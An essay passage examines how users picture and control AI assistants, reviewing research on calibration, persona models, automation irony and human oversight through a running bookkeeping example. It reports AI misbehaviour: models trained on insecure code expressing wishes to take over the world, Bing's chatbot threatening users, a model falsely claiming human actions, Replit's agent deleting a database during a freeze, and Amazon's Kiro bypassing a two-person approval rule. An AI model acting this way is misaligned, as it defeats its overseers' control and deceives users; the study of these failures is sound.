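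People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have been more confident in the right one only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users normally don't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also describe a calibration gap: people's confidence matched the answers' true accuracy less closely than the models' confidence did.

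Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers selected explanations whose wording, such as "I am not sure", matched the model's internal confidence. People's own answers didn't improve, probably because most of them knew too little about the subjects to find better ones. The bookkeeper is in a stronger position because she can check the bank feed.

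Steyvers and colleagues used models that are now old, and chose many questions on which the models were unsure. Their participants also didn't see a series of results they could learn from. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience helps. People discussed a series of difficult questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

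Even with feedback, people only partly learned to distrust an unreliable assistant. In one experiment, 123 students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers chose the fifth question because the student was unsure of it, and the assistant always disagreed with the student's answer. An assistant that had been wrong on all four earlier questions still changed the minds of 61% of students. The researchers had told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to use false information, so it was probably more misleading than an assistant that merely makes mistakes.

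The need for feedback is a serious problem for the second position, because users are supposed to learn how the system behaves from feedback. As Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly ask about things they don't already know. The consequences of bad advice may take months to appear, have several possible causes, or never become clear. Programmers have an advantage over most users because faulty code often crashes, whereas the bookkeeper's swapped payments won't cause a crash.

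She could instead ask the assistant how sure it is, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current models are, on average, more confident than they are accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports the same for all eight models it tested on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions involving images. The gaps ranged from 10.1 points, for Claude Sonnet 5, to 59.6 points. Higher confidence usually went with higher accuracy, so low reported confidence is a useful warning. But a 10-point gap matters near the threshold for handing over a task. If the assistant reports 95% and is right 85% of the time, the bookkeeper loses an average of 5 minutes on each task she hands over.

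Models have the same trouble when they apply the delegation rule to themselves. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models made good decisions about attempting tasks on which failure was costly. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they chose badly. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked.

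### When the model changes

If the bookkeeper learns her assistant's error boundary, she has learned it for only one version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Her experience with the old version could now lead her to trust wrong predictions.

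They tested this with the Marvin game. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 rounds and 85% for the next 75. In the later rounds, some players saw errors on the same kinds of object as before, and others saw errors on only some of those kinds. A third group saw errors on objects that Marvin had previously labelled correctly. This group did worse than players whose Marvin never improved, because they had to relearn which objects Marvin got wrong.

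Ordinary retraining can easily produce this kind of update. Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction systems on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always more accurate overall, but in the worst result, for a system predicting deaths in hospital, it failed on 60% of the cases the first version had got right. Adding a penalty for new errors during training removed some of them with little loss of accuracy. These systems were far simpler than language models, but a developer of either can improve average performance while introducing errors where users don't expect them.

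The doctor had a year to learn the first version, and a language model may not stay in service much longer than that. Jones and colleagues used a February 2025 version of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had phased out by the time they published their results in November 2026. Users can stay on an older version of some products for a while, but they eventually have to learn a new error boundary.

Suppose the bookkeeper wants reasonable assurance that a new version clears her threshold of 0.9. She would have to see it do the job correctly 29 times in a row, since a version that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of doing that. At two such jobs a week, this would take more than three months. Even an assistant that succeeds 95% of the time would probably fail at least once in 29 attempts, and then she would have to keep testing.

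She could save time by keeping a folder of old invoices with known answers, including the awkward ones, and running each new version on them in an afternoon. She would learn whether the new version still confuses equal amounts, but not whether it fails in new ways that she hadn't thought to test for.

Supporters of the second position can reply that knowledge of mechanisms also goes out of date. The prediction that a language model will fail at unusual ciphers no longer holds for models that can use tools, and a developer could change how compaction works in the next release.

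Some knowledge of how these systems behave, and some of how they work, stays true from one model version to the next. Language models have filled gaps in their information with plausible inventions through many versions, and a user can know this without knowing why. An instruction typed into a conversation has also remained text in the context window, whichever model processes it. The case that users need only know how the system behaves is stronger for broad tendencies, such as inventing plausible information, than for detailed knowledge of which invoices go wrong.

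A user may not discover even the broad patterns in how the system behaves, but she doesn't have to learn them from her own mistakes. Developers and independent testers can try each new version on many more tasks than she ever will and tell her where it fails. The better-informed drivers in the cruise-control experiment likewise learned that system's limitations from a lesson before they set off.

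## The case for treating the assistant as a character, and what metaphors do

Test results help with tasks somebody has tested, but users keep giving AI assistants new ones. People handle the same problem when they work together. A bookkeeper who has never seen her newest colleague deal with a customer who paid an invoice twice still expects him to call the customer before refunding anything, because he is careful and hates having to undo his own work.

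Supporters of the third position think she can predict an AI assistant in much the same way. She would ask what a character like this one knows and wants, and expect it to behave accordingly. They say she already has this skill, so she doesn't need lessons about tokens or months of tracking how well the assistant performs. Critics reply that this approach gets users into trouble, because the assistant isn't a person and will eventually do something no person would.

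### The intentional stance

The idea of predicting a machine this way long predates chat assistants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, you predict from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, for example that it won't respond because it is unplugged. From the design stance, you assume that it works as its makers intended and trace the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent and ask which move would be most sensible, given its goals and information.

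By 1971, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from their design. A player's best hope was to work out the computer's strongest move and expect it to make that move. Dennett wrote that anyone could refuse to treat the computer this way, but they would lose to it.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the method in steps. First you decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. Then you work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a starting rule, you assume it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Next you work out what desires it ought to have. Finally you predict that it will act to further its goals based on its beliefs.

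Users can apply this method without settling whether a machine has a mind. Dennett pointed out that a chess player reaches the same prediction whether she talks about the computer's beliefs and desires or about its stored information and goals. Likewise, the bookkeeper can predict that her assistant won't chase a customer whose payment appears in the bank feed, because it has that information and its goal is to chase people who haven't paid.

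But she can easily misapply the rule about beliefs. A colleague's experience includes what she told him in January, while the assistant has only what is in its context window or a separate store. If a summary has dropped her instruction to "leave last year's accounts alone", the rule, correctly applied, gives her no reason to expect the assistant to obey it. She therefore has to know a little about how the system works to use the intentional stance well.

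Dennett also said that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, and that predictions from the intentional stance fail wherever the design is less than ideal. These are the cases where a user most needs to step in. He recommended changing stances to suit the task. Someone playing against the chess computer would take the intentional stance, someone redesigning it the design stance, and someone repairing it the physical stance.

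### Chatbots as role-play

Treating a chess computer as a rational player works because chess has a clear goal, but a chat assistant's goals are less obvious. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggested that the system is playing a part. Before the user's first message, the product supplies text describing a helpful assistant. The model then produces a likely continuation, which is the kind of thing such an assistant would write. Users can talk about what the character believes and wants without supposing that the language model itself has beliefs or wants. Shanahan and colleagues thought this would better equip people to "predict, explain, and control" these systems.

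Shanahan and colleagues warned against imagining the system as an actor who has studied the part in advance. It is closer to an improviser, as the game of twenty questions shows. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may pick nothing and just give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues noted that a system could avoid this by recording an object in a hidden monologue. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, so regenerating the answer may no longer change the object they name.

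Users can use the same procedure to tell different kinds of falsehood apart. Suppose the assistant tells the bookkeeper that a payment was for invoice 1041, and she suspects it wasn't.

- If the assistant made the number up, generating the reply several times should produce several different numbers.
- If it is playing an honest character but has wrong information, the number should stay the same. Shanahan and colleagues' example was a model trained before the 2022 World Cup that still names France as champions.
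- If it is playing a deceptive character, the number may also stay the same, but its answers should change with what the other person knows. A dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knew only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knew only its age. One person could expose the lie by playing both buyers.

The bookkeeper could try the first test in a minute, without knowing anything about the model's internals. Getting the same number every time wouldn't show that the assistant was right, because a misread scan would give her the same wrong number each time. Shanahan and colleagues derived these tests from their account but didn't run experiments on them.

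Their account also explains why an assistant's manner can change during a conversation. Each exchange adds to the description of the character, so users may change the role the system is playing without meaning to. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened some users and told others that it loved them. Shanahan and colleagues thought it had slipped into stock roles from its training text, such as the rejected lover. If they were right, starting a new conversation should work better than arguing with an assistant that has begun to behave strangely.

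None of this makes the behaviour harmless. An agent with access to a bank account moves real money, whatever part it is playing.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had only been pretrained. They said it was unclear whether the comparison would still hold after the further training that commercial assistants receive.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has since argued that it largely does. The argument starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict how a text continues. To do this, the model has to represent the people in the text. In the paper's example, partly written by a Claude model that had only been pretrained, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.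 Writing this takes some representation of what each of them wants. By predicting novels, interviews and forum arguments, a model learns to simulate a huge cast of characters, or personas, including fictional robots.

A developer can get a rough assistant from such a model without further training by giving it a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and having it write the Assistant's next turn. According to the persona selection model, post-training selects one of the characters the model can play and refines it. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If developers reward a reply, the Assistant becomes more like a character who would give it.

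People who use the finished product mostly interact with this character. Marks and colleagues distinguish it from the language model much as a reader distinguishes a character from its author. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant.

The best evidence for treating the assistant as a character comes from experiments in which a small change in training had wide effects. Betley and colleagues trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. If training had only taught a habit, the models should have written insecure code and otherwise stayed the same. But someone who slips security holes into other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious, so training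 that rewards this behaviour favours a malicious character.

The explanation also predicts that training a model to write insecure code won't make it malicious in general if the user explicitly asks for that code, because writing it on request isn't a sign of malice. Other researchers confirmed this by using the same insecure code and changing only the requests. Marks and colleagues compare this training to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

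Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after training of this kind. They could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern. It also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in its pretraining text, so the bad behaviour seems to have drawn on a type of character the model had already learned.

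Marks and colleagues conclude that it is useful to reason about AI assistants in human terms. Much of their advice is for developers. For instance, they warn against training an assistant to deny knowing its standing instructions when it could decline to reveal them, because the denial is a lie and may teach the model that the Assistant is a liar. Users can't retrain the model, but they can follow the advice to use a character's known traits to help predict what it will do in new situations.

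Treating the assistant as a character sometimes means expecting it to make claims that only a human could truthfully make. One Claude model, running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and red tie. A model that builds its Assistant partly out of human characters will occasionally produce such claims. If the bookkeeper's assistant tells her that it went through the paper file in the office, she should take this as something a diligent clerk would say, not as evidence that the file was checked.

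### What the character doesn't explain

Assistants also do things that no sensible character would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the equation was correct, but answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed its answer. Other models have stated that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

Marks and colleagues compare such errors to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may not have known better. In the same way, a language model may be trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant and doing it badly. Marks and colleagues say their account predicts human-like intentions, while the language model's abilities limit how well it carries them out.

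This is a serious limitation for users. The bookkeeper might be able to predict from the character that her assistant will try to match every invoice correctly, but not whether it will succeed. Its apparent intentions were fine when it swapped the two £480 payments. Thinking of the assistant as a character may even make such mistakes harder to predict, since people already tend to judge how difficult a task is for a language model by how difficult it is for humans. The distinction between trying and succeeding also makes the persona selection model hard to refute, because a badly played character can look much like no character at all from the outside.

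Marks and colleagues are unsure how much their model explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the language model has no goals of its own and is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. At the other, it has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters to get a result that none of them aims for.

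Users who judge an assistant by how sincere it seems could be misled even when the character it plays isn't lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth as he knew it, but the system would still have misled the user.

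Marks and colleagues report a test of their own that is evidence against the view that the language model only predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message promising it a pleasant dice problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to complete it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the same model before post-training typically gave each outcome about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected what the model wrote in the user's message. Marks and colleagues think the character might be influencing text outside its own turns, or the language model might have acquired preferences of its own.

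Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could make assistants less like characters, although they noticed no such change during 2025. Users need the character to be stable as well as real, but Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which some conversations, such as emotional ones, made models drift away from the Assistant character.

### Lanier and other critics

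Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, rejects the character altogether. The subtitle of his 2023 New Yorker essay, *There Is No A.I.*, says that there are ways to control the technology, "but first we have to stop mythologizing it". He told UnHerd that treating AI as a new, alien intelligence reduces people's choices and tends to paralyse them. He would rather people saw it as a new form of social collaboration, a mash-up of what people have made. TechCentral.ie reports that he compares a language model to Wikipedia, a vast document assembled from the work of many people.

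Lanier is mainly concerned with how society manages the technology, but a user can apply the idea too. When an answer looks odd, the idea prompts her to ask whose work the answer might draw on and whether those people knew anything about a firm like hers. A user who thinks of the assistant as a clerk is less likely to ask this.

Other critics worry about people who take the character at face value. Shanahan and colleagues, who recommend talking about characters, warn that a naive user who believes a chatbot has human desires and feelings is open to emotional manipulation. Dennett came to have a similar fear, and warned in an Atlantic essay, discussed in Schliesser's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), that "counterfeit digital people" could destroy civilisation. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reports that he wanted severe penalties for anyone who disabled the watermarks that identify AI output.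 One reader objected there that Dennett's own philosophy gave him little ground to complain, since it can be useful to treat these counterfeit people as if they were real.

The two views are compatible, because people can use the intentional stance to predict what a machine will do even when they know it is a machine. Dennett's warning was about machines that pass for people.

Telling users not to see a mind in an AI system may not work. Madeline Reinecke, writing on an Oxford University ethics blog, argues that basic facts about human psychology make the habit common and perhaps irresistible. If so, it would be more practical to teach users which of their expectations about people don't hold for AI systems.

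### One request seen five ways

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to match the March payments to invoices, check each one against the bank feed, and leave last year's accounts alone. The assistant later replies that it has matched and checked every payment. How she pictures the assistant affects what she expects from it and what she misses.

| How she pictures the assistant | What it helps her predict | Where it lets her down |
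|---|---|---|
| A careful clerk | It will probably understand "the March payments" as a colleague would, and flag a customer who paid twice | She takes "checked them all" as a clerk's word, and expects the ban on last year's accounts to last |
| A character played by a language model | The reply will sound like a careful clerk's, whether or not every check took place | She has no idea which matches are wrong |
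| A machine that predicts text | It may invent an invoice number it can't read, and may lose the ban when a summary replaces the conversation | She can't guess what it will do about a customer who paid twice |
| A tool | It can't pay anyone if she has withheld that function | She expects the same input to give the same result, as a calculator would |
| A mash-up of people's work | It will handle ordinary bookkeeping better than the firm's own odd rules | She doesn't expect it to act, for instance by changing an entry in the ledger |

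The first two rows are easy to confuse, but they lead users to behave differently. A user who thinks of the assistant as a clerk accepts its final message as a report of what happened. Only the role-play version of the character metaphor, in which the assistant is a part being played, gives her reason to treat that message as a line of dialogue and check it against the bank feed.

No single metaphor covers everything the bookkeeper needs. The character metaphor is most useful when she is wording a request, because it helps her guess how the assistant will fill the gaps she leaves. The machine and tool metaphors are more useful when she is deciding what to check and what to forbid. Shanahan and colleagues recommend moving freely between metaphors, much as Dennett recommended changing stances. A chess player usually knows when the computer has broken down, but the bookkeeper may keep thinking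 of the assistant as a clerk long after she should have switched to thinking of it as a machine, because nothing on the screen prompts her to change.

### What descriptions change

When companies call a product an assistant or a companion, they give users a metaphor for understanding it. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether such descriptions matter. They told each participant that a travel-booking bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, or gave no description. The "bot" was a trained human worker who didn't know which description the participant had seen, so the quality of the service didn't depend on the description.

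In the first study, of 140 people, those who read a description likening the bot to a toddler or a teenager expected less of it than those who read one likening it to an executive or a professional. After using it, they rated it more usable (4.02 against 3.58 on a five-point scale) and were more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42). Khadpe and colleagues think people judged the bot by how far it beat or missed their expectations. A second study, of 120 people, compared five descriptions ranging from toddler to professional, and only the toddler description raised ratings much. But 80 other people, who saw only a description and didn't use the bot, were much keener to try the versions that sounded competent (2.95 against 1.5). A company therefore has a commercial reason to promise competence even if its users end up less satisfied.

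Almost all of these results concern liking and intention, and the researchers measured even the "desire to cooperate" with a questionnaire. An analysis of the chats found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used. The one clear change in behaviour was that people talked longer when the description suggested a warm character, such as a toddler or a trained professional. Those conversations averaged 101 words instead of 82 and lasted about four minutes longer. Khadpe and colleagues noticed that these participants also asked more questions and explored more of what the bot could do. Such exploration might help users direct a system, since people often don't know what to ask for, but the study didn't measure whether participants got better holidays. Participants also had no planted errors to catch and nothing to stop or undo.

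*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two more recent experiments that bear more directly on control. The researchers based three videos, each under five minutes long, on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained next-word prediction. Another presented them as tools and gave tips on writing prompts. The third presented them as companions and compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge each watched one of these videos or none.

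People then rated how fully language models possess 40 mental capacities, on a seven-point scale. Those who had seen the companion video gave an average of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. They credited the models with more thought and emotion, but no more hunger or tiredness. But they didn't trust the output more. Their trust averaged 4.31, against 4.77 for people who had seen the tool video. The tool video also left people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39, against 4.70 with no video), though nobody tested whether they could.

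Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight hard, two-choice factual questions after reading a response from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that divers could visit a sunken city and then that the government had banned diving there.

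The companion video again changed what people believed about language models, but it didn't make them follow Theta more. On average, people gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had watched. Everyone agreed less often with responses that contradicted themselves, and the machine video strengthened this tendency. People who had watched it agreed with 57% of these responses, compared with 62% across all groups.

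That is some evidence for thinking of the system as a machine, although the metaphor came with a lesson about next-word prediction, and their effects can't be separated. It also doesn't directly test the third position. The companion video presented language models as beings that understand people, whereas Shanahan and Marks want users to remember that a language model is playing the character, a description that neither experiment gave anyone.

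The extra wariness also depended on a visible flaw. Across all the groups, participants agreed with Theta slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The bookkeeper's swapped payments contained no contradiction for her to notice.

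## The case that control should not depend on what users understand

The swapped payments would not have looked wrong to the bookkeeper, no matter how she pictured her assistant. Supporters of the fourth position think she shouldn't have had to notice. They want products that stay safe for people who know little about them and aren't paying much attention, much as a single-lever tap works for people who know nothing about plumbing.

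Designers can use limits, defaults and reversible actions to give users control that doesn't depend on what they understand. A limit is something the system can't do whatever the model outputs. For example, an assistant can't pay anyone if the firm hasn't given it access to the bank's payment function. A default is a setting that holds until somebody changes it, so it protects people who never open the settings page. A reversible action is one the user can undo, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it.

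The product might, for instance, treat every match as provisional until ordinary software has compared the name on the payment with the name on the invoice. That check would have caught the two £480 payments, but only if a designer had anticipated the mistake. Making actions reversible also lets users undo mistakes that nobody predicted. If a backup makes mistakes quick to repair, the bookkeeper can badly overrate the assistant and still save time.

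The position is least useful for directing a system. The assistant cannot work out from a limit or a backup what the user meant by "clear the old unmatched items". The position mainly addresses how to protect users who fail to notice an error or notice it too late.

### Ironies of automation

Much of the argument for this view is older than generative AI. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often saw human operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them, but they could automate only the tasks they knew how to specify. The operators were left with the rest, which usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

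Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Monitoring therefore requires an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even an operator who stayed alert would face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, and then told the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

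Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without use. An operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, and a takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has just heard an alarm hasn't had that time. After a year of handing over her reconciliations, the bookkeeper may likewise have forgotten which suppliers tend to bill the same amount.

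Bainbridge proposed some of the fourth position's remedies. She wanted the system to shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. She wanted a reliable automatic response where a failure takes only seconds, and if engineers couldn't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is out of control. An assistant that can't read an invoice number fails obviously if it leaves the field blank, but not if it fills in a plausible number.

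But Bainbridge thought operators still needed to understand the process they controlled. Written procedures can't cover every event, so operators have to fill the gaps, and they can invent a new strategy only if they know the process well. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She doubted that classroom lessons would be enough without practice, which suggests that an afternoon of lessons on how language models work would not be enough for users.

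The bookkeeper has one advantage over a plant operator: she can usually pause her assistant without much disruption and check last week's matches against the bank feed at her own pace. Bainbridge concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Bainbridge's argument is stronger against products that expect users to supervise an agent while it works, including by answering a long series of permission prompts, than against products that ask them to review finished work.

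### Policies that rely on a person

Governments have nevertheless made human monitoring a standard safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The documents cover algorithms that help officials decide, for example, whether to release a defendant before trial or which families to investigate for child neglect. Green found three approaches to human oversight and thought all of them fail.

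| What the policy requires | Why Green thinks it fails |
|---|---|
| No significant decision may rest solely on automated processing | An agency can comply by having someone rubber-stamp the output |
| A person must have discretion to override the algorithm | People tend to override it in the wrong cases |
| Human involvement must be "meaningful" | No policy defines the word, and its usual ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

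People can err by trusting an algorithm too much or by overriding it badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff managed to override many of their screening tool's errors.

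Policies that call for "meaningful" involvement usually expect the overseer to understand how the algorithm works. Green argues that explanations and transparency, the proposed ways to provide this understanding, have not made people in experiments better at spotting errors.

Green also objects that a safeguard that only looks effective makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it may never change one.

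Oversight policies can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial-recognition match, the companies that made the system blamed its users, and so did the police chief. The chief himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies, who had chosen to put the system into use, were more responsible than the detective who used it. A line under a chat window telling users to check important information can shift blame in a similar way, if the company that wrote it knows that few people will check.

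Green proposes institutional oversight rather than removing people from these decisions or banning algorithms altogether. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the report, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

This supports the fourth position's claim that the important choices come before anyone uses the system. But the algorithms in Green's survey mostly make predictions about people, and an official often can't find out whether a prediction was right. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned for trial, whereas the bookkeeper can check the bank feed. Evidence that people oversee algorithms badly also doesn't show that institutions would oversee them better.

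### Feeling in control

The cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues gives interface designers another reason to doubt that understanding is what matters. In it, 24 people watched a video on how to use a writing assistant, and another 24 watched one that also explained how the assistant worked. Both groups said they felt strongly in control. When the researchers asked why, people said they could ask for a suggestion when they wanted one, then edit it or turn it down. Suggestions were also short, so people still did much of the writing themselves. Rismani and colleagues concluded that designers who want to support users' control of writing assistants should perhaps worry less about what users understand and more about what they can do.

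With 48 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the groups felt equally in control. A bigger problem is that people can feel in control without being in control. A reject button lets users correct an error, but it doesn't make them more likely to notice it. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions. Nobody described leaving one in, but some people appear to have done so, judging by the records. The two groups also reported similar control even though one let through more mistakes.

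Some controls don't even give them that power. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to affect a system, such as a broken stop button. Summer Yue's typed "STOP OPENCLAW" turned out to be one. People can also have control that they don't feel. If the bookkeeper withheld the payment function in January, that restriction still protects her in June, when she has forgotten it. A company that measures control by asking users how in control they feel could therefore make the product worse while its scores improve.

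Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 publicly reported incidents for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They found that what people can know, see, stop and undo when systems fail depends heavily on how much an agent does between the times it involves a person. Whoever deploys the agent decides how much that is, and the same model can leave users in very different positions.

When Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife, he could close the window. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database even though the founder had declared a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of the deletion only afterwards. At Amazon, an agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve any production change. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, and the affected customers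 had never dealt with the agent.

A lesson on how language models work would not have helped those customers. It might not have saved the founder's database either, but an account without permission to delete the database would have. Such limits can fail too. In the Amazon case a safeguard was in place, but the agent's inherited access let it bypass the safeguard. Adding more approvals would not solve the problem either, since Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found all 12 both among agents that involved the user at every step and among those that didn't. Their sources record failures that reached the news, so they can't show how often limits prevented one.

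### Who answers for the system

The main objection to the fourth position is about responsibility. When an agent sends money to a thief or deletes a database, someone has to answer for it, and it is unfair to blame a person who had no way of knowing it could happen. If designers make it unnecessary for users to understand the system, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed.

The same worry came up in the debate over weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners and diplomats demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force without saying exactly what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tried to define it, borrowing from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who think people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia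 stops them from going outside to help a stranger fails the first condition, because they can see the reason to act but can't act on it. Someone acting after brainwashing fails the second, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these two ideas into conditions for machines, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that a system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so its behaviour would change if either were different. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without mistakes, but it relied on the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record alone therefore doesn't show that a system is tracking the right thing.

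Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. The same person must understand all of this. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders will take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Everyone means well, but no one satisfies the tracing condition. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

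Neither condition requires anybody to be watching when the system acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can control a system from a distance, through its design, the rules for its use, or changes to its surroundings. A driverless car that can't cope with cyclists could be under meaningful human control on a road that cyclists can't enter. Closing the road to cyclists is a limit, so this account has more in common with the fourth position than the phrase "human control" suggests. But somebody still has to understand the car well enough to know that it can't cope with cyclists.

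Not everyone uses the phrase this way. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of medical writing on the subject, finds no consistent account of which conditions are essential, though tracking and tracing come up often.

Sterz and colleagues start from the person doing the overseeing. They assume that the point of oversight is to reduce risk, and say that a person does it effectively if she has four things:

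- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which a person may be unable to do when exhausted or numbed by a dull job.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk. A manager who must keep a hiring system fair and also fill posts with the best candidates may feel a conflict.

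They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and that an effective overseer needs all three as well as fitting intentions. These four conditions come in degrees. An overseer needs enough knowledge for the task, not perfect knowledge.

Limiting users' choices can weaken the sense of responsibility that the objection is meant to protect. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash. A product that makes every important decision in advance may leave its user feeling uninvolved in the outcome.

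### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose the owner of the twelve-person firm lets the assistant pay invoices of up to £500 without approval, and tells the bookkeeper to keep an eye on it. An email arrives, apparently from a regular supplier, with new bank details. The assistant updates the supplier's record and pays a £480 invoice without approval, as the £500 limit allows. The email came from a thief, and the bank can't recover the money.

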